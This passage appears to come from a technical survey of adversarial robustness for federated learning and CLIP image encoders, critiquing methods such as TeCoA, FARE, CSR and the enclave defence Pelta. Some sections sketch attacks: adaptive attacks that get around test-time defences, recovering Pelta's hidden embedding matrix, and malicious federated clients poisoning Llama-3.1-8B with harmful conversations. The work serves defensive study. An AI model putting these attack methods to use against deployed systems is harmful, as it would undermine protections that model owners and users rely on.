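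The test was weak because the altered texts came from a fixed collection and were not optimised against the trained models. One of them adds "and false is not true" to the end of a film review. An attacker with a copy of the model could search for more effective changes, so the real success rates are probably higher.

Pang and colleagues did not include malicious clients in their experiments, so they did not test the geometric median on the problem it is meant to solve. They also do not report training time, memory use or the number of attack steps, so readers have to estimate FedEAT's time and memory requirements from the formula.

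### Later federated work

*SafeLM* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) is similar to FedEAT in design. It combines LoRA, PGD on embeddings and a median at the server with encryption and other safeguards. The paper reports results for an unnamed model with 7 billion parameters on AdvGLUE, a fixed collection of altered texts. FedAvg reached 87.3% clean and 63.7% robust accuracy, FedAvg with adversarial training reached 85.1% and 74.2%, and SafeLM reached 86.9% and 77.3%.

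A gain of more than 10 points from adversarial training is far larger than FedEAT's, but there are reasons to doubt it. To save bandwidth, SafeLM's clients send only +1 or −1 for each parameter. Under the rule as printed, a parameter gets +1 if it rose by at least the median size of all changes, and −1 otherwise. If changes are spread evenly around zero, three quarters of the parameters get −1, including many that hardly moved or rose slightly. Training would then push most parameters down in every round. The paper also tests the detection of harmful content on CIC-IDS2017, a network traffic dataset for detecting intrusions. Mohammad and Bayazıt do not compare SafeLM with FedEAT.

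*FedLNS* (2026) tested a GPT model against malicious clients, though without adversarial training. Raising the share of malicious clients from 0 to 40% increased the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, by 28% under FedAvg, 18% with a median and 36% with a trimmed mean. FedLNS's own method kept the increase to 3%, but the model trained with it had a perplexity of about 1,250 even without malicious clients, so it had learned very little.

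Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, tested a more realistic attack, in which malicious clients fine-tune on harmful conversations. When 30% of clients were malicious, the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B handled safely, by a keyword test, fell from 90.8% to 51.7% under FedAvg. The share was only 60.2% with Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that keeps several updates, and 51.5% with the trimmed mean. They did not test the geometric median, but it relies on the same assumption that harmful updates lie far from honest ones.

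Tao and colleagues propose a defence that trains a small classifier in advance to recognise malicious LoRA updates. Its best version restored the share to 91.9%, but it relies on each client to train an extra adapter for inspection, which a dishonest client could fake. The classifier's examples of honest updates also came from ordinary fine-tuning, so a federation that trains adversarially would probably have to retrain it on updates from adversarial training.

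## Making the encoder robust before clients receive it

Lorica, FedAPT and FedEAT have clients attack their own data. Alternatively, one organisation with good hardware could adversarially train an encoder on public images and send it to the clients, which would then adapt it with ordinary training. The phone that needs 6 minutes for one adversarial pass over 1,000 images with ViT-B could freeze the robust encoder and train only a classifier on top. It would embed every image once, in about 16 seconds, and reuse the embeddings in later rounds.

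This plan requires an encoder that is robust on the clients' kind of images and stays robust while they adapt it.

### The losses of TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE

TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE all start from CLIP, update every parameter of its image encoder and leave the text encoder alone. TeCoA, from 2023, applies adversarial training to CLIP's usual way of classifying images. With I(x) for the embedding of an image and t<sub>c</sub> for the embedding of a text such as "a photo of a cat", its loss is

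$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\cos(I(x+\delta),\, t_y)\right)}{\sum_c \exp\left(\cos(I(x+\delta),\, t_c)\right)} .$$

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses of this loss. The loss compares images only with the texts of the training classes, so training can distort the embeddings of everything else. It also doesn't constrain the length of an embedding, because it uses cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. Changes in length don't affect CLIP's own classifications, but they can affect LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP's encoder and was trained on embeddings of the original length.

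PMG-AFT, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, introduced, adds two terms:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_0(x+\delta)\right) + \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x+\delta)\,\|\,p(x)\right),$$

where p stands for the class probabilities of the model in training and p<sub>0</sub> for those of the original CLIP. The first new term keeps the model's answers on attacked images close to the original CLIP's answers on the same images. The second, much like TRADES, asks for the same answer with and without the attack.

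The original CLIP may still be a useful teacher, even though attacks fool it easily, because PGD computes each attack against the model in training and the attack may work less well on the original. Adding the first term to TeCoA raised average clean accuracy from 46.99% to 58.28% and robust accuracy from 26.96% to 28.44%. Adding the second term raised robust accuracy to 32.04% but lowered clean accuracy to 55.72%. The paper describes the method as keeping features close to the original model's, but the loss compares class probabilities. A version that compared features by Euclidean distance did much worse, with 38.32% clean and 22.90% robust accuracy.

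FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, uses neither labels nor texts. Its loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \left\| I(x+\delta) - I_0(x) \right\|^2 ,$$

where I<sub>0</sub> is the original encoder. Training thus moves the embedding of an attacked image to where the original CLIP put the unaltered one. If the loss gets close to zero, anyone can swap the new encoder for the old one without retraining whatever depends on it.

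A theorem in the paper links this distance to classification. If an embedding of length ℓ moves by a distance r, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2r/ℓ. The earlier picture had a similarity of 0.26 to "cat" and 0.24 to "dog", so "cat" stays ahead as long as neither similarity changes by 0.01 or more. For an embedding of length 10, the theorem guarantees this if the attack moves the embedding by less than 0.05.

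Schlarmann and colleagues trained both TeCoA and FARE for two passes over ImageNet, with ten attack steps. They estimate that this took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. CLIP went through 400 million images 32 times, and two passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million images are 0.02% of that. The attack, the update and a pass through the original encoder take 24F per image instead of 3F, which raises the share to 0.16%.

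They then put the new encoders into LLaVA without retraining anything else. The table shows LLaVA's average score across two captioning tasks and two sets of questions about images.

| Encoder | Budget in training | Score, clean | Score under attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 55.2 | 24.0 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 61.6 | 19.0 |
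| FARE | 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 |

FARE's advantage is mostly on unaltered images, as expected from a loss that keeps embeddings close to the original encoder's. LLaVA with FARE still lost more than half of its score under attack.

### Whether PMG-AFT is lightweight

PMG-AFT updates the whole image encoder and takes more computation per update than TeCoA, although Qiao and colleagues list it among "lightweight methods" that avoid the heavy computation of full-scale adversarial training. With K attack steps, and F as the computation for one forward pass, TeCoA takes 2KF + 3F. PMG-AFT adds a forward and backward pass for the unaltered image (3F) and a forward pass through the original CLIP (F), for a total of 2KF + 7F.

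The paper mentions attacks with both two and ten steps and doesn't make clear which it used in training. The training times, though, fit only two steps:

| Training | Seconds per pass over the data | Compared with ordinary training | Formula, 2 steps | Formula, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 234 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TeCoA | 551 | 2.4 times | 2.3 times | 7.7 times |
| PMG-AFT | 849 | 3.6 times | 3.7 times | 9 times |

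PMG-AFT took little compute because it used few attack steps and little data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained CLIP's ViT-B/32 for ten passes over TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 small images in 200 classes. At 849 seconds per pass, that takes 2.4 hours on two desktop GPUs.

A client that ran PMG-AFT on its own images would need more compute and memory than with plain adversarial training. With two attack steps, it would use 11F per batch instead of 7F, and it would have to hold a second encoder in memory. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured memory use of 18.4 GB for PMG-AFT and 14.0 GB for TeCoA. PMG-AFT was faster in their test, at 660 seconds per pass compared with 801 for TeCoA. Since PMG-AFT does all of TeCoA's computation and more, the difference must come from the software.

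#### The 4.99-point gain

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that PMG-AFT improved robust accuracy by an average of 4.99 points over TeCoA on 15 data sets that the model had not trained on. That average also includes a sixteenth data set, TinyImageNet, where PMG-AFT was 4.5 points behind. Without TinyImageNet, the average gain is about 5.8 points. Nearly a third of the total gain comes from CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy rose from 40.82% with TeCoA to 66.99% with PMG-AFT.

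The ten-step attack behind these figures, with a budget of 1/255, was too weak to find many errors. The undefended CLIP still classified 17.38% of images correctly under it, but only 1.74% under AutoAttack. TeCoA classified 10.33% correctly under AutoAttack, and PMG-AFT 17.91%.

### Attacking captions and descriptions

Two later methods replace the short class texts with richer ones. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) observe that TeCoA's attacks mainly push an image away from its class name. An attacked photograph of a dog on a red sofa stays fairly close to a caption that mentions the sofa, so training on the attack does little to protect the model's recognition of sofas or the colour red.

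QT-AFT uses a model with 8 billion parameters to write a caption of about 50 words for every ImageNet photograph. Its loss is FARE's plus a weighted term that matches each attacked image to its own caption among all the captions in the batch. Like FARE, it makes two passes over ImageNet with ten attack steps, and its attack budget is 4/255.

Using class names instead of captions in the same loss lowered average robust accuracy from 25.8% to 23.3%. Keeping the captions but removing their adjectives and adverbs gave 24.3%, and removing their nouns gave 23.2%. However, removing nouns raised robust accuracy from 14.6% to 20.8% on photographs of textures, whose class names are adjectives such as "striped".

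SAFT, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, uses a language model to write several descriptions of each class rather than of each image, for instance that a platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill. It keeps the five descriptions whose text embeddings are closest to that of the class name, which should remove invented ones. The attack lowers the image's average similarity to all five. Training takes ten passes over TinyImageNet with two attack steps and a budget of 1/255. SAFT builds on the loss of TGA-ZSR, an earlier method that guides the model's attention with the class text. SAFT needs 38.8 GB of memory, almost three times as much as TeCoA.

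Both teams compared their method with earlier ones on data sets the models had not trained on. The table gives average accuracy, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. The two tests differ in budget, training data and image encoder, so the scores are comparable only within each test.

| Method | Waseda and colleagues, clean | Robust at 4/255 | Zhang, Huang and colleagues, clean | Robust at 1/255 |
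|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3% | 21.8% | 43.08% | 23.64% |
| PMG-AFT | 43.1% | 23.6% | 37.42% | 26.69% |
| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% | 58.68% | not tested |
| TGA-ZSR | 51.1% | 10.3% | 54.58% | 28.89% |
| QT-AFT | 51.6% | 25.8% | not tested | not tested |
| SAFT | not tested | not tested | 55.27% | 30.06% |

PMG-AFT was more robust than TeCoA in both tests, by 1.8 and 3.1 points, but neither test reproduced the 8.72-point gain in clean accuracy that Wang, Zhang and colleagues reported. The two methods were level on clean accuracy in Waseda and colleagues' test, which fine-tuned on ImageNet. PMG-AFT's clean accuracy was almost 6 points lower than TeCoA's in Zhang, Huang and colleagues' test, even though that test fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues had.

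SAFT beats TGA-ZSR by 3.85 points under PGD with 100 steps but by only 1.17 under AutoAttack, which is about as much as SAFT's own results vary between runs. The choice of five descriptions also looks lucky. Average robust accuracy on four data sets was 45.35% with four descriptions, 53.21% with five and 48.62% with six, with no visible trend. Zhang, Huang and colleagues chose the number using data sets that were also in the main comparison. When they trained on ImageNet instead, PMG-AFT was slightly more robust than SAFT (32.78% compared with 30.82%), though its clean accuracy was 8 points lower.

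SAFT also protects mainly against the small changes used in its training. With changes of up to 4/255, its robust accuracy was 8.65%, and no other method in that comparison did better.

QT-AFT's advantage seems to disappear with a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, where its average robust accuracy was 24.66%, compared with 25.53% for FARE and 24.95% for TeCoA. The reversal is due to one data set, PCAM, which contains microscope images of lymph nodes with and without cancer. FARE got 48.0% of these right both with and without the attack, so it probably gave the same answer for every image. Without PCAM, QT-AFT leads with 24.3%, compared with 23.5% for FARE.

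### Adversarial pre-training from the start

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Double Visual Defense* that short fine-tuning on ImageNet lowers accuracy too much on other data sets. TeCoA with a budget of 2/255 classified 80.1% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 75.5% for ordinary CLIP. But accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions, fell from 68.9% to 47.6%. They attribute the drop to overfitting on a data set with too little variety.

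Their alternative, ΔCLIP, uses adversarial examples throughout the training of the image encoder, on pictures and captions from the web. The attack tries to make each picture match somebody else's caption. To save computation, most of the training uses small images and few attack steps:

| Stage | Image size | Attack steps | Budget | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
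| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Assuming two operations per parameter for each image patch, the image encoder used roughly 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, about 500 times the 10<sup>19</sup> estimated the same way for FARE. A federation could hardly do this training itself, but it could use an encoder that somebody else had trained and published.

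The next table compares the encoders on data sets they were not trained to classify, except ImageNet for TeCoA and FARE. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under two strong 100-step attacks at 4/255. EuroSAT contains satellite images.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Stanford Cars | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, L/14 | 76.6% / 0% | 71.7% / 0% | 79.4% / 0% | 61.4% / 0% |
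| TeCoA, L/14 | 74.9% / 42.5% | 39.6% / 13.1% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 22.5% / 6.5% |
| FARE, L/14 | 70.8% / 35.4% | 43.9% / 9.7% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 18.2% / 11.1% |
| ΔCLIP, H/14 | 74.8% / 60.0% | 63.3% / 42.9% | 91.7% / 88.0% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

ΔCLIP's robust accuracy on cars is almost seven times FARE's, and it loses far less clean accuracy on ObjectNet. But the comparison is uneven, because ΔCLIP is a larger model (H/14 has about twice as many parameters as L/14), takes larger images than TeCoA and FARE, and learned from different data. The data alone can matter a great deal. An L/14 model trained on another web collection, without any attacks, classified 89.6% of the cars correctly. The comparison doesn't include an H/14 model with ordinary training on ΔCLIP's data, so we can't tell how much training on attacks reduced clean accuracy. Differences in data or size can hardly explain the gap in robustness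 on cars, though, because the original CLIP scored 0% under attack on every data set.

At 16 bits, ΔCLIP's image encoder takes up about 1.3 GB. That is no problem for a hospital, but it would use most of the 1.6 GB that a phone has free.

### When clients fine-tune on ordinary data

Federations tend to form around specialised data, on which robust encoders perform worst. FARE classified only 18.2% of the satellite images correctly without an attack, and its accuracy on the lymph node images was apparently no better than chance. A hospital would therefore have to train at least part of the model on its own images. Because FARE needs no labels, the server could also fine-tune the encoder on public medical scans before sending it out, but none of these papers includes that experiment.

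#### Keeping the encoder frozen

If a client trains only a linear classifier on the frozen encoder, an attack can shift an image's embedding no further than it could before that training. Whether the shift changes the predicted class depends on where the client's classifier puts its class boundaries. If an attack can move embeddings by up to 2, an image whose embedding lies 3 away from the nearest boundary is safe, but one that lies 1.5 away may not be. Ordinary training separates the unaltered embeddings without aiming for any particular distance from the boundaries.

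The client could aim for it at almost no cost. With w<sub>c</sub> for the classifier's weights for class c, a shift of length r reduces the lead of the correct class y over class c by at most

$$r\,\|w_y - w_c\| .$$

The client can add this amount to the score of each wrong class during training, which prepares the classifier for the worst shift without running an attack. The client would need r, which the server can estimate on public images.

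Wang, Xie and colleagues provide the best evidence on ordinary training after robust pre-training. They trained LLaVA on top of ΔCLIP in the usual way, without attacks. The standard recipe freezes the image encoder and trains the language model and the layers that connect the two.

| Encoder | Later training | Captions (COCO), clean | At 4/255 | Questions (VQAv2), clean | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
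| Original CLIP | Ordinary | 121.7 | 4.4 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| ΔCLIP | Ordinary | 120.1 | 100.1 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| ΔCLIP | Adversarial, budget 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| ΔCLIP | Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

Ordinary training of a language model with billions of parameters left most of the protection intact. Continuing with adversarial training added only 4 to 5 points at 4/255, but up to 11 points on the questions at 8/255. This second round also depended on the robust encoder. The same procedure with the original CLIP produced a model that did not work at all.

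These results support freezing a robust encoder in a federation and skipping adversarial training on the clients. However, they come from a single encoder and from centralised training on varied images. Clients with few classes and few images could learn much worse decision boundaries.

#### Changing the encoder

The protection is less certain if clients fine-tune the encoder itself. Nothing in an ordinary loss penalises sensitivity to small changes, so training is free to use fragile features again if they help on unaltered images. With a low-rank adapter, the possible damage depends on the adapter's size. If an attack shifts a layer's input by h, the adapter BA changes the layer's response to that shift by

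$$\|BAh\| \le \|BA\|\,\|h\| .$$

A client that keeps BA small therefore limits how much sensitivity each layer can regain, although the effects can build up over many layers.

Direct measurements are missing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did fine-tune the original CLIP on unaltered images, which lowered its robust accuracy from 17.38% to 13.79%. Under AutoAttack, however, the original CLIP had almost no robustness even before this fine-tuning.

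Two federated experiments are more worrying. In FADE, the shared model lost about two fifths of its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 80% of the clients trained normally and the rest trained adversarially. If the server supplied a robust encoder, no client would train adversarially. However, FADE's networks were small and started from scratch, so the loss may be smaller for a pre-trained encoder with adapters. Lorica limits its final retraining on unaltered images to a tenth of the layers, because changing the wrong layers reduces robustness too much.

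Nobody appears to have published a federated test in which clients fine-tune a robust encoder on ordinary data. Such a test would have to track robust accuracy over many rounds, since small losses could add up. The server could do this itself by running AutoAttack after each round on the public images it used to train the encoder. If robustness began to fall, the server could stop the training or repeat some of the adversarial training centrally.

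## Defences that leave training unchanged

A client that lacks the resources for adversarial training and has no robust encoder for its kind of images can still defend its model after training. Several methods for CLIP try to recognise an attacked image at inference and undo the change before classifying it. Another approach uses protected hardware to stop a model's users from computing the input gradient that PGD needs.

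### Undoing the perturbation at inference

Xing, Zhao and Sebe introduced test-time counterattack (TTC) in 2025. As *FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains, TTC relies on the fact that a little random noise shifts the embedding of an attacked image less than that of an ordinary one. TTC adds such noise and measures the shift. If the shift is unusually small, TTC changes the pixels by gradient ascent to push the embedding as far as possible from where the attacker put it.

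Deng and colleagues found that this test often fails to tell attacked images from ordinary ones, so FPT-Noise compares two noise levels. With I(x) for the embedding of image x, and η<sub>4</sub> and η<sub>32</sub> for random noise of size 4/255 and 32/255, it computes

$$\tau = \frac{\|I(x+\eta_{32}) - I(x)\| - \|I(x+\eta_{4}) - I(x)\|}{\|I(x)\|} .$$

Suppose an embedding has length 10, the weak noise moves it by 1, and the strong noise moves it by 5. Then τ is 0.4, which is above the threshold of 0.32, so FPT-Noise applies a full counterattack. If the strong noise moves the embedding by only 3.2, τ is 0.22, and FPT-Noise shrinks the counterattack to exp(−1), or 37%, of its size. It doesn't shrink the counterattack if the counterattack lengthens the embedding by more than 12.5%, which is another sign of an attack. It also adds flipped and cropped versions of the image to steady the prediction.

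TTC and FPT-Noise push the embedding away from its current position without a target. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, use a blurred copy of the image as a target. They found that about 90% of the gradient's energy in CLIP lies in the finer patterns of an image, which blurring removes. Blurring therefore changes the embedding of an attacked image much more than that of an ordinary one. Their method, CSR, works like this:

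1. Blur the image and embed both versions.
2. If the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, classify the image as it is.
3. Otherwise, take three steps of gradient ascent on the pixels, with a step size of 2/255 and a limit of 4/255, to increase

$$\cos\left(I(x+\delta),\, I(x_{\text{blurred}})\right) - \cos\left(I(x+\delta),\, I(x)\right).$$

4. Classify the version with the highest value.

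Both teams tested on the same 16 data sets but used different versions of CLIP. The table gives average accuracy, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-10 at 1/255.

| Test | Method | Clean | Robust | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 61.51% | 2.70% | not given |
| Deng and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | TTC | 59.75% | 39.17% | 26 ms |
| Deng and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | FPT-Noise | 60.39% | 55.11% | 44 ms |
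| Nie and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 63.6% | 1.0% | 3.4 ms |
| Nie and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | TTC | 55.0% | 24.5% | 35 ms |
| Nie and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | R-TPT | 63.3% | 51.2% | 176 ms |
| Nie and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | CSR | 62.9% | 58.1% | 4.2 ms unaltered, 26 ms attacked |

R-TPT adjusts CLIP's text prompt separately for each image, using many randomly altered versions of that image. CSR is faster because it does not correct most images that haven't been attacked. When it does correct an image, it takes the equivalent of eight forward passes through the image encoder, two for the check and six for the three correction steps. Plain classification takes one pass, so the expected ratio of eight is close to the measured 7.8.

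The main advantage of these methods is their clean accuracy. CSR lost 0.7 points compared with CLIP, whereas the fine-tuned encoder FARE lost 13.5 in the same test. A client can also install CSR on its own, without labels or the server's involvement.

TTC gave little protection against a stronger attack. In Deng and colleagues' test, its robust accuracy fell to 6.89% under AutoAttack at the same budget, while FPT-Noise scored 56.86%. Nie and colleagues ran only the gradient-based part of AutoAttack, at 4/255. On general object data sets, CSR scored 66.4%, R-TPT 28.4% and TTC 0.6%. CSR also withstood a small adversarial patch in the corner of the image (57.3% on ImageNet), but not an attack that alters colours across the whole image (3.7%). Blurring doesn't remove a colour change, so the target in the third step is also wrong.

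### Attacks that take the defence into account

The attacker in Deng and colleagues' tests knows CLIP's weights but doesn't know that a defence is running. Nie and colleagues vary the attacker's goal but report no adaptive attack on CSR. Such an attack treats the defence and the model as one function and searches for an image that the two together get wrong.

Adaptive attacks matter because some earlier defences only obscured the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to a multiple of 32 before classification. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot find the adversarial examples that still exist. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published a way around such defences called backward pass differentiable approximation. As Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023) describe it in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in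 Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, the attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass but replaces the obstructive step in the backward pass with a similar function that has a useful gradient. A rounded picture looks much like the original, so the attacker can skip the rounding in the backward pass. If a defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over several draws.

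The same approach should work on CSR. At each step, the attacker would run CSR, compute the gradient of CLIP's loss at the corrected image, and use it to update the original image. This is a reasonable approximation because the two images differ by at most 4/255. Each step would take about 10F instead of 2F, so the attack would need about five times as much computation, which is not a major obstacle.

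An attacker could also try to keep the similarity to the blurred copy above 0.85, so that CSR would not correct the image. Nie and colleagues give some reason to think this is hard. Attacks confined to coarse patterns needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as fine ones did with 2/255. But an attacker can still use some fine patterns if the similarity stays above the threshold. Nie and colleagues did not measure how often an attack can stay above it and still change the predicted class.

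Some of CSR's published scores call for caution because they are higher on attacked images than on unaltered ones. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, CSR classified 63.0% of unaltered images correctly and 66.3% of attacked ones. On aircraft models, the figures were 22.7% and 31.2%. Nie and colleagues suggest that attacked images contain information about the decision boundary. PGD uses the correct label to push an image away from its class, so a correction that reverses the push can leave the image more typical of that class than the original. An attacker who knew about CSR would avoid revealing this information, and could do better on these datasets even by leaving the images unchanged.

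The averaging attack that Liu and colleagues used on their own method, CLBP, left R-TPT with 45.80% robust accuracy on Caltech101 and 12.77% on texture photographs. Running ordinary PGD from eight starting points instead of one lowered CLBP's robust accuracy from 85.2% to 54.9% on pet photographs and from 57.6% to 37.8% on textures. A single run had therefore missed many successful attacks, which restarts can find without any knowledge of the defence.

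### The 49.77% on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet seems to show test-time methods far ahead of adversarially fine-tuned encoders. SCC, a test-time method that looks for consistent predictions across altered versions of an image, scored 49.77% under PGD-10 at 1/255. The encoders scored between 14% and 21%. Nie and colleagues tested several of the same methods with the same attack, budget and size of encoder, ViT-B/32, and got a different ranking:

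| Method | Type | Liu and colleagues, clean | Robust | Nie and colleagues, clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Fine-tuned encoder | 34.89% | 18.89% | 51.2% | 47.6% |
| PMG-AFT | Fine-tuned encoder | 36.12% | 21.43% | not tested | not tested |
| FARE | Fine-tuned encoder | 48.79% | 14.00% | 42.4% | 40.0% |
| TTC | Test-time | 49.39% | 38.41% | 44.0% | 24.6% |
| SCC | Test-time | 56.03% | 49.77% | not tested | not tested |
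| CSR | Test-time | not tested | not tested | 56.8% | 37.1% |

In Nie and colleagues' test, both fine-tuned encoders were more robust than CSR.

The training data may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues say the fine-tuned encoders were trained on ImageNet. But Deng and colleagues report exactly the same clean accuracy for TeCoA and PMG-AFT, and they fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, which covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

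The attacks probably differed too. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who knows every part of the defence, but their two scores for TTC are identical to those of Deng and colleagues, whose attacker knew nothing about the defence. If SCC was tested in the same way, the comparison is unfair, because the fine-tuned encoders faced an attack on their own weights, while SCC would have faced images designed to fool a CLIP model without SCC.

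Nie and colleagues seem to have used attacks that were too weak against the fine-tuned encoders. Even at 4/255, FARE's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 48.0% to 45.9%, whereas Wang, Xie and colleagues measured a drop from 70.8% to 35.4% with a larger version of FARE. The simplest explanation is that Nie and colleagues computed the attacks on the original CLIP and reused the images for every defence. Neither comparison can therefore show whether a client is better off with a test-time method or a robust encoder.

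A client can also combine FPT-Noise with a robust encoder. Deng and colleagues added it to FARE, which raised average robust accuracy from 29.07% to 35.41% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. The gain is modest, but an attacker who gets past FPT-Noise still has to fool the robust encoder, a second defence that the original CLIP lacks.

### Hiding the input gradient in an enclave

In a federation, every participant has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. To prevent this, Queyrut and colleagues' method, Pelta, runs the model's first layers inside a trusted execution environment (or enclave), a part of the processor whose contents the device's owner cannot read. The remaining layers run in ordinary memory.

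A vision transformer first cuts the picture into patches and turns the pixel values x<sub>p</sub> of each patch into a vector

$$z_p = x_p E + e_p ,$$

where E is a matrix shared by all patches and e<sub>p</sub> encodes the patch's position. The gradient for the pixels is

$$\nabla_{x_p} L = \left(\nabla_{z_p} L\right) E^{T} .$$

The user can still compute the gradient for z<sub>p</sub>, but needs E to translate it into changes to pixels. Hiding a layer in the middle of the network would not work, because the enclave would have to pass correct gradients back to the earlier layers.

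Pelta hides so little of the model because enclaves have limited memory. TrustZone-type enclaves, common on phones, offer up to 30 MB in some settings, while large transformers often exceed 500 MB. Pelta needs an estimated 12 MB for ViT-B/16 and 15 MB for ViT-L/16. Language models would be harder to protect because their first layer is a table of token embeddings, which takes up 262 MB for 32,000 tokens with 4,096 16-bit numbers each.

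Queyrut and colleagues simulated the enclave by withholding the hidden values from the attacker. They attacked 1,000 images that each model had classified correctly, with a budget of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet. APGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. The table gives robust accuracy without and with Pelta.

| Model | Data set | PGD, without | PGD, with | APGD, without | APGD, with |
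|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 88.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 87.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 0.0% | 93.9% | 0.0% | 86.5% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 (convolutional) | ImageNet | 0.0% | 76.8% | 0.0% | 73.4% |

These scores are high because the attacker was weak. The attack replaced the hidden layers with a random transformation to turn the gradient back into an image, so its changes to a transformer's input were not much better than noise. Convolutional networks did worse, probably because the gradient after their first layer keeps the picture's spatial layout.

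A more capable attacker could probably work out E. The enclave must pass z<sub>p</sub> to ordinary memory, where the rest of the network runs. If the attacker raises one pixel value in a patch by 1, z<sub>p</sub> changes by exactly one row of E. For ViT-B/16, E has 768 rows and a 224 × 224 picture has 196 patches, so each altered picture can reveal 196 rows. Four altered pictures and one for reference would be enough. The other hidden component, e<sub>p</sub>, is a constant that cancels when the attacker subtracts one output from another, although Queyrut and colleagues argue that hiding both trained components prevents such a reconstruction.

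The attacker doesn't need those five pictures if the backbone is public and clients train adapters while leaving the first layer frozen. E is then the same as in the published model, which anyone can download. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that the defender train its own first layers. The attacker could still run PGD on the original public model and hope the examples transfer. When Qi and colleagues tested such an attack on adversarially trained transformers, it did about as much damage as an attack with full access. Pelta also does not stop attacks that use only the model's outputs, such as the Square Attack in AutoAttack.

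### Paying per query or paying in training

Adversarial training costs a client extra computation once, whereas CSR costs extra for every image the client classifies. For adapters on a frozen backbone, K attack steps add 2KF per training image and pass. CSR adds F to each image that it leaves alone and 7F to each one that it corrects. If a client makes P passes over n training images, and CSR corrects a share q of its queries, the two costs are equal after

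$$Q = \frac{2K n P}{1 + 6q}$$

queries. The table applies this to several clients, assuming that the client's encoder is a CLIP model on which CSR works as published. The adapter examples use 50 rounds of five passes, as in the calculation for Sylva. The prompt example has the data and rounds of FedAPT's main experiment.

| Client's training | Extra computation in training | Break-even, no images corrected | Break-even, all images corrected |
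|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters, 1,000 images, 250 passes, 10 attack steps | 5,000,000F | 5,000,000 queries | 714,000 queries |
| Adapters, 1,000 images, 250 passes, 3 attack steps | 1,500,000F | 1,500,000 queries | 214,000 queries |
| Prompts, 80 images, 30 passes, 3 attack steps | 14,400F | 14,400 queries | 2,100 queries |
| Robust encoder from the server, ordinary training | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A clinic that classifies 200 scans a day would take 68 years to reach 5 million queries, the point at which CSR has used as much computation as adversarial training of adapters with ten attack steps. It would reach the break-even point with FedAPT's prompts, 14,400 queries, in 72 days. A traffic camera that classifies ten pictures a second would reach the first point in six days and the second in 24 minutes. R-TPT is slower than CSR, taking 52 times as long per image as plain CLIP. If its computation is in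 proportion, the break-even point for the client with ten attack steps falls from 5 million queries to about 100,000.

These figures compare only computation, and the defences do not offer the same protection. Researchers have attacked adversarially trained models directly, but no one has measured CSR's robustness to an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could also increase the client's workload by submitting images that trigger the correction, since each takes four times as much computation as an image that passes the check.
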